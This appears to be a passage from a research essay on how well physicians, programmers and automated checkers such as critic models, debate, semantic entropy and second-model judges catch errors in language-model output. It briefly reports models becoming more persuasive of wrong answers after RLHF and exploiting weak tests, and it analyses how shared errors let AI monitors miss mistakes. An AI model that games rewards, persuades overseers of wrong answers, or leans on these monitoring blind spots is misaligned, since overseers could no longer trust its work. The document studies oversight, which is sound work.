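Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested people who did know the subject. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of an assistant called CORA and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. CORA searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and wrote its answers with Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. The wrong answers were CORA's own, since the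 researchers didn't plant any errors.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 17 of them, a miss rate of about 35%.

That average combines results that differ greatly. The table covers only cases in which the physician was right at first. The totals in the first row were calculated from the percentages that Chanda and colleagues published.

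| | Physician thought a source supported CORA | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 424 | 97 |
| CORA was wrong | 23 (5%) | 25 (26%) |
| Physician gave way to the wrong answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Errors that got through, as a share of all cases | 3.5% | 2.1% |

The physicians had good reason to trust answers with apparent support, which were wrong about a fifth as often. But they missed about eight times as large a share of the errors in them, so slightly more errors went unnoticed per case. The counts of 15 and 2 are too small to show that this difference is real, but they do show that a higher miss rate can cancel a large fall in errors.

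Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the misses. The wrong answers that seemed supported may have been more plausible to begin with, perhaps because they were close to something in a real textbook. Physicians who already leaned towards believing an answer might also have read its sources less critically. A stronger test would be to show some physicians a wrong answer with its sources and others the same answer without them.

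The physicians also had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which working on the task first reduced overreliance but took more effort. Physicians who read the assistant's answer first might therefore miss more errors than these did.

### Doctors and planted errors

Some researchers plant errors so that they know what a checker should find. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary care physicians. Each handled 18 patient messages, with an AI-drafted reply to each, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not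 adequately address the errors, which suggests a miss rate of around 70%, yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with unaltered recommendations.

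The trial did not report a miss rate, but if the bad advice affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases fell by roughly 29 percentage points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colored warning light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. This suggests that how many errors people miss depends on what they see alongside the answer.

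These two trials used models of different generations, but comparing them wouldn't show whether GPT-5.1's errors are harder to spot than GPT-4o's, because the researchers designed the errors and the two groups of physicians saw different advice and took different tests. Chanda and colleagues compared five models, including GPT-5, on their question sets, but their physicians saw answers from only one. None of these studies varied the capability of the model whose errors the physicians checked.

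### More encouraging results

In some clinical studies, people seem better at checking model output. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model. The researchers found that cardiologists who used the model usually identified its hallucinations, and that their assessments contained fewer errors overall. The trial involved nine cardiologists and 107 patients, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. However, the 6.5% comes from the general cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out errors they missed. Measuring the exact miss rate would require a separate count by someone who had looked for every error.

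*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined the notes of doctors who received a model's summary before seeing a patient. A program could barely distinguish these notes from those of doctors who received no summary, which is good evidence that doctors in that clinic weren't copying the model's assessments wholesale. The analysis didn't look at cases with known errors, so it doesn't show whether the doctors caught errors.

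People can remove most errors from a text when they already know what it should say. *For the record* cites research on medical notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who attended the consultation can notice that a note has the wrong drug. Omissions may be harder to find because nothing on the page looks wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject doesn't already know what the answer should say.

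An assistant can still be useful to people who miss some of its errors. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people with AI assistance outperformed people without it in 85% of the studies. On average, though, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. The physicians who used CORA fit the first finding, since they corrected almost five wrong answers for every right one they gave up.

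### Programmers and data analysts

Programmers can run code, which should make errors in it easier to find, but only if they test the part that is wrong. The ten students in Wen and colleagues' experiment ran the programs and still accepted almost half of the wrong ones that the model wrote after RLHF.

Experienced analysts seem to check more closely only once something has made them suspicious. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes a study of 22 professionals who checked analyses produced by AI. They first looked at what the tool had done. When something looked off, they checked whether the results made sense. An analysis with a reasonable procedure and a believable result might never prompt that second check. Looking over the data helped people catch errors in one study but made them overconfident about incorrect results in another.

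An older experiment by Perry and colleagues, cited in *scicode-lint* (2026), found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The experiment compared assisted with unassisted work, so it can't show whether better assistants make the problem worse. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) plans a study of professional practice that will focus more on how developers reason about generated code than on measuring their assessments of it. The study should help explain why developers miss errors, but it won't provide a miss rate to compare between models.

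*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that its participants were unable to detect hallucinated information in explanations of an automated system's behavior. The estimate is too imprecise to support this, because its margin of error includes both no ability to detect hallucinations and a fairly strong ability.

### How much depends on the conditions

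Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task had only three minutes, so we should expect lower miss rates where people have more time. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators could only search the passage for the parts that seemed relevant. They would surely have caught more errors with an hour and no limit on tools. But the time limit doesn't explain why they missed more after RLHF than before, since it was the same both times.

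Whether people spend the extra time in practice depends on how much effort checking takes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may need longer to edit AI drafts than to write the replies themselves. A physician who checked every draft that thoroughly would have no reason to use the tool. Better models could lead people to check less, because each check seems less worthwhile after many correct drafts, though the studies above didn't test that.

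Experienced people can also be misled by a machine's errors, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated ratings without any written argument, so fluent language can't have caused the drop, and people may defer to a machine for reasons unrelated to how its answers sound.

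Written advice can have a similar effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. The people who gain most from good advice may therefore be the least able to reject bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a reason to expect high miss rates on the errors that remain after selection.

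Money seems to affect how well people catch errors less than time or knowledge does, at least in the amounts researchers pay. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and most judgements were still wrong after the language model was trained with the first reward model. A doctor or lawyer who could be sued for a mistake has a much stronger incentive, but many physicians in Biro's simulation sent faulty drafts unchanged even though they knew that doctors are responsible for what they send.

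### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate persuasion from selection by showing people the same false claims in the styles of an older and a newer model. They would start with questions that both models answered wrongly. Experts with no time limit would identify each false claim and record what it takes to disprove it, such as a quick search, a full reading of a source or a calculation. Sorting errors by how often people miss them would be circular, because the experiment is meant to measure that.

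Editors would then write each false claim in both styles without changing what it claims. Each checker would see a claim in only one style, chosen at random, mixed in with correct answers written in the same two styles. The correct answers are needed to identify checkers who miss no errors only because they reject everything. These checkers would all have the same time and tools, and a second group could have more of both.

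The difference in miss rates between the two styles would measure persuasion. To measure selection, the researchers would apply the older style's miss rates to the mixture of errors each model makes. Suppose that, in the invented example above, the newer style raised the miss rate on subtle errors from 60% to 75% and had no effect on blatant ones. The overall miss rate would rise from 22.5% to about 47%, with 16 percentage points of the increase coming from selection and 9 from persuasion. People would miss about 3.3 errors, fewer than the original 4.5 but more than the 2.7 expected from selection alone.

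Wen and colleagues' reading task comes closest to this design, because it kept the wrong answer fixed while changing the argument. But it compared two stages of training for one small model, not successive models that people use. The full experiment would also need to be much larger than most of the medical studies. Chanda and colleagues' result on resisting wrong advice, for example, rests on 48 judgements of wrong answers. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a miss rate of 40% from one of 50% takes nearly 400 such judgements for each style, and more if the same people make many of them.

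## Whether automated checks catch what people miss

A program can check far more answers than a person has time for, and its accuracy doesn't drop after a long run of correct ones. But an automated check reduces undetected errors only if it catches some that people would have missed. For example, a program that finds only invented references adds little for a reader who already looks up every reference.

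Developers have three main ways to check an answer automatically. Each compares the answer with something different, and that largely determines which errors it can find.

| Check | What it compares the answer with | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model criticizes or grades the answer | The second model's knowledge and reasoning | Mistakes that the second model recognizes | Mistakes that both models make |
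| Repeated sampling | The same model's other answers | Guesses that change from run to run | Wrong answers that the model gives every time |
| Sources or executed tests | A document, or the result of running the code | Claims that the source doesn't support, and code that fails a test | Errors in the source, and faults that no test covers |

### Critics and their false alarms

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out faults in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the programmers to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers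 used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

Programmers from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, also reviewed code without help. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught many more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. Because inserted bugs aren't typical of a model's own mistakes, the researchers also tested CriticGPT on faults that ChatGPT had produced and a rater had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of these comparisons.

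CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. When programmers started from CriticGPT's draft and deleted what they disagreed with, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's. These reviews contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

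False alarms become a bigger problem as the model under review improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 160 wrong answers and 80 right ones. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones. About six out of seven alarms are then false, and a reviewer may stop reading them.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that people had missed. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT objected to an answer, a second person reviewed it with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found real errors that a person had overlooked. However,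 the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers to which CriticGPT objected. Some reviewers may also have believed a false objection.

Critics didn't significantly help programmers judge solutions to hard competition problems. The programmers had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running either. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, whereas the critic had one attempt to find the bug in an incorrect one. Critics may do worst on problems at the limit of what models of their generation can solve. Larger critics missed fewer inserted bugs, but the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to catch as many of them as CriticGPT through scale alone.

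### Giving the other side a turn

A critique can be wrong too, and a reader who doesn't know the subject may not be able to tell. In a debate, a second model argues for a different answer and can point out flaws in the first model's case. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on QuALITY, the set of reading questions Wen and colleagues used in their RLHF experiment.

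Two copies of a model read a story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, either a person or another model, saw the arguments but not the story. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Questions judged correctly | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Judge reads the story |
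|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person as judge | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

(The last figure for people comes from earlier research on the same kind of question.)

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. The judge became less accurate with more persuasive advisers, much as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did after RLHF. More persuasive debaters improved the judge's accuracy, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When the researchers discarded judgements below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and people had judged 94% of those correctly.

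In the experiment, one of the two debaters always had the right answer. In ordinary use, two models may reach the same wrong answer, in which case neither may argue for the right one. The judge also needed verified quotations because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct. The debaters had more information than the judge but did not necessarily reason better, so the results don't show whether a judge could follow a debate about something beyond its ability, such as a difficult proof.

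### Asking the same model again

A model that guesses often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to differ.
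2. Group the answers by meaning. A program that judges whether one statement follows from another can put "1932" and "It opened in 1932" in the same group.
3. Work out the share *p* of answers in each group, and calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*. It is zero if every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread over more groups.
4. Treat the answer as doubtful if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

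Suppose that, of ten answers about when a bridge opened, four give 1932, three give 1934, two give 1929 and one gives 1937. The entropy is about 1.28. If nine answers agreed and one didn't, it would be about 0.33. Without the step that groups answers with the same meaning, ten ways of writing the same date would look like disagreement.

According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors better than the probabilities a model assigns to individual words, and developers can use it without retraining the model. But if a model answers a question ten times with the same wrong year, the entropy is zero, as it would be if it gave the correct year every time.

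Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree should work better for missing facts than for popular misconceptions. A model that never learned a stranger's birthday is likely to give several different dates, whereas one that has learned a superstition may repeat it every time. Tuning can also make agreement less informative. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement among a tuned model's answers no longer reliably matched how often it was right.

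### Whether errors become more consistent

The value of sampling depends on how many of a model's errors vary between runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

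error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 as its errors become more random. For example, if a model answers a four-option question ten times and picks the right option four times and each wrong option twice, its incoherence is 0.6 when error is calculated from squared differences.

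Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included graduate-level science questions and software repair. On every task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors were.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could partly explain why longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. But even on the same question, replies longer than the model's median had less consistent errors than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a sign of an unstable answer. However, raising the reasoning limit made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

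Size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest, the errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. If that holds for other models, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of the errors on easy questions as models grow, while remaining useful on hard ones. That would be unfortunate, because people probably check easy answers least. (The researchers defined easy questions as those on which the largest Qwen3 model reasoned briefly, so people might not find the same ones easy.)

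These figures may also overstate what a simple sampling check would detect. For the science and MMLU questions, the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt from one sample to the next. Repeating an identical prompt would probably produce less variation.

Averaging several answers also does not remove consistent errors. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias, the consistent part of the error, stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers would therefore remove only the variance, by about 97%.

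### Different models, same mistakes

A second model can catch an error that the first one repeats every time, as long as the second model doesn't share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
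|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

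Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this. But when someone relies on a second model to check the first, an error that both models make goes undetected, whatever the reason they agree.

This agreement leads a judge to accept errors if it marks an answer right whenever it matches the judge's own. Suppose the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge accepts 30% of the first model's errors. At the random rate of 33%, it would accept about 17%. Kim and colleagues tested judges of this kind and found that they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones. The judges also understated the accuracy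 of stronger models, because a judge of this kind marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is different.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes account of the models' probabilities. It compares observed agreement, *c*_obs, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, *c*_exp:

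similarity = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so their expected agreement, *c*_exp, is about 65%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is about 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

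The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Scaling and tuning may therefore make models more accurate but less useful for checking each other's answers.

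Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge written answers from 39 models, without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and differences in accuracy didn't fully explain this. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller model had got 41% right when the same questions were multiple choice. If it was no more accurate without the options, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers. The study doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

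More recent models can also share mistakes. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave 100 multiple-choice questions to five models from different companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Turkish, and 977 of the 1,000 answers were right.

The 23 wrong answers were to only 12 questions. Five of these questions had more than one wrong answer, and in each case the wrong answers were all the same. Half of the ten answers to a question on calculating the risk of carrying Duchenne muscular dystrophy were wrong. Half were also wrong on the smallest human chromosome, where the models chose chromosome 22, which older teaching gave as the smallest, instead of 21.

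Three of the five questions received only two wrong answers each, and both could have come from one model answering in two languages. The other two questions received five wrong answers each, which must have come from at least three models. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because they chose these questions after seeing the results. They suggest that a second model may offer limited protection on such questions.

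The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much protection a second answer still gives. A randomly chosen wrong answer matches a second answer, drawn from the other nine to the same question, 22% of the time. On the two hardest questions, this rises to 44%. If errors had fallen at random across questions and options, the match rate would be below 1%. A second answer would still have differed from most of the wrong ones, but someone would then have had to find out which was right.

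### What a second checker adds

If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the second instead misses 60% of the errors the first missed, together they miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, twice as many. For a model that gives ten wrong answers per 100 questions, that is 1.8 undetected errors instead of 0.9. Adding a third checker that misses 60% of the remaining errors reduces the share to 10.8%, which is still more than two independent checkers would miss.

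Testing two checkers separately doesn't show how many errors both will miss. A second checker that misses 30% of all errors can miss a larger share of those that got past the first, if it is better at catching the errors the first also catches. To measure that share, a developer has to test the second checker on the errors the first missed. The same applies to a person working with a program, since their combined miss rate depends on how often the program misses what the person misses.

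McAleese and colleagues trained a classifier, separate from their critic models, to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, the critic models still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Two checks can therefore complement each other even when both rely on similar language models.

Extra checkers also add false alarms. If two checkers each object to 10% of correct answers, independently of each other, at least one will object to 19% of correct answers. Requiring both to object would reduce that to 1%, but would let through every error that either checker missed.

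### Where an independent answer exists

Running code gives a result that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so a good test can catch a mistake that every model makes. More capable models should also improve this check, because they can propose tests for unusual cases that a programmer might forget. But if a model misunderstands the task and writes both the program and the tests, the program may pass because both contain the same error. Using few tests is also risky, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing only the two easiest tests.

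Sources can provide similar independence for factual claims. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that an assistant restricted to approved sources can also decline to answer when it finds no evidence. The sources still have to be right, since a textbook that follows the older teaching on chromosomes would confirm the wrong answer. The checker also has to interpret the sources correctly. Fan and colleagues' source checker was less reliable at judging whether a source supported a claim than at judging whether the source existed.

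For some questions, no source or test can settle the answer. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with an average correlation of about 0.65 between two models from different companies. The researchers treated the human ratings as correct but acknowledge that they are subjective. The models may share a mistake, or they may agree on something the human raters overlooked, and asking another model wouldn't settle which.
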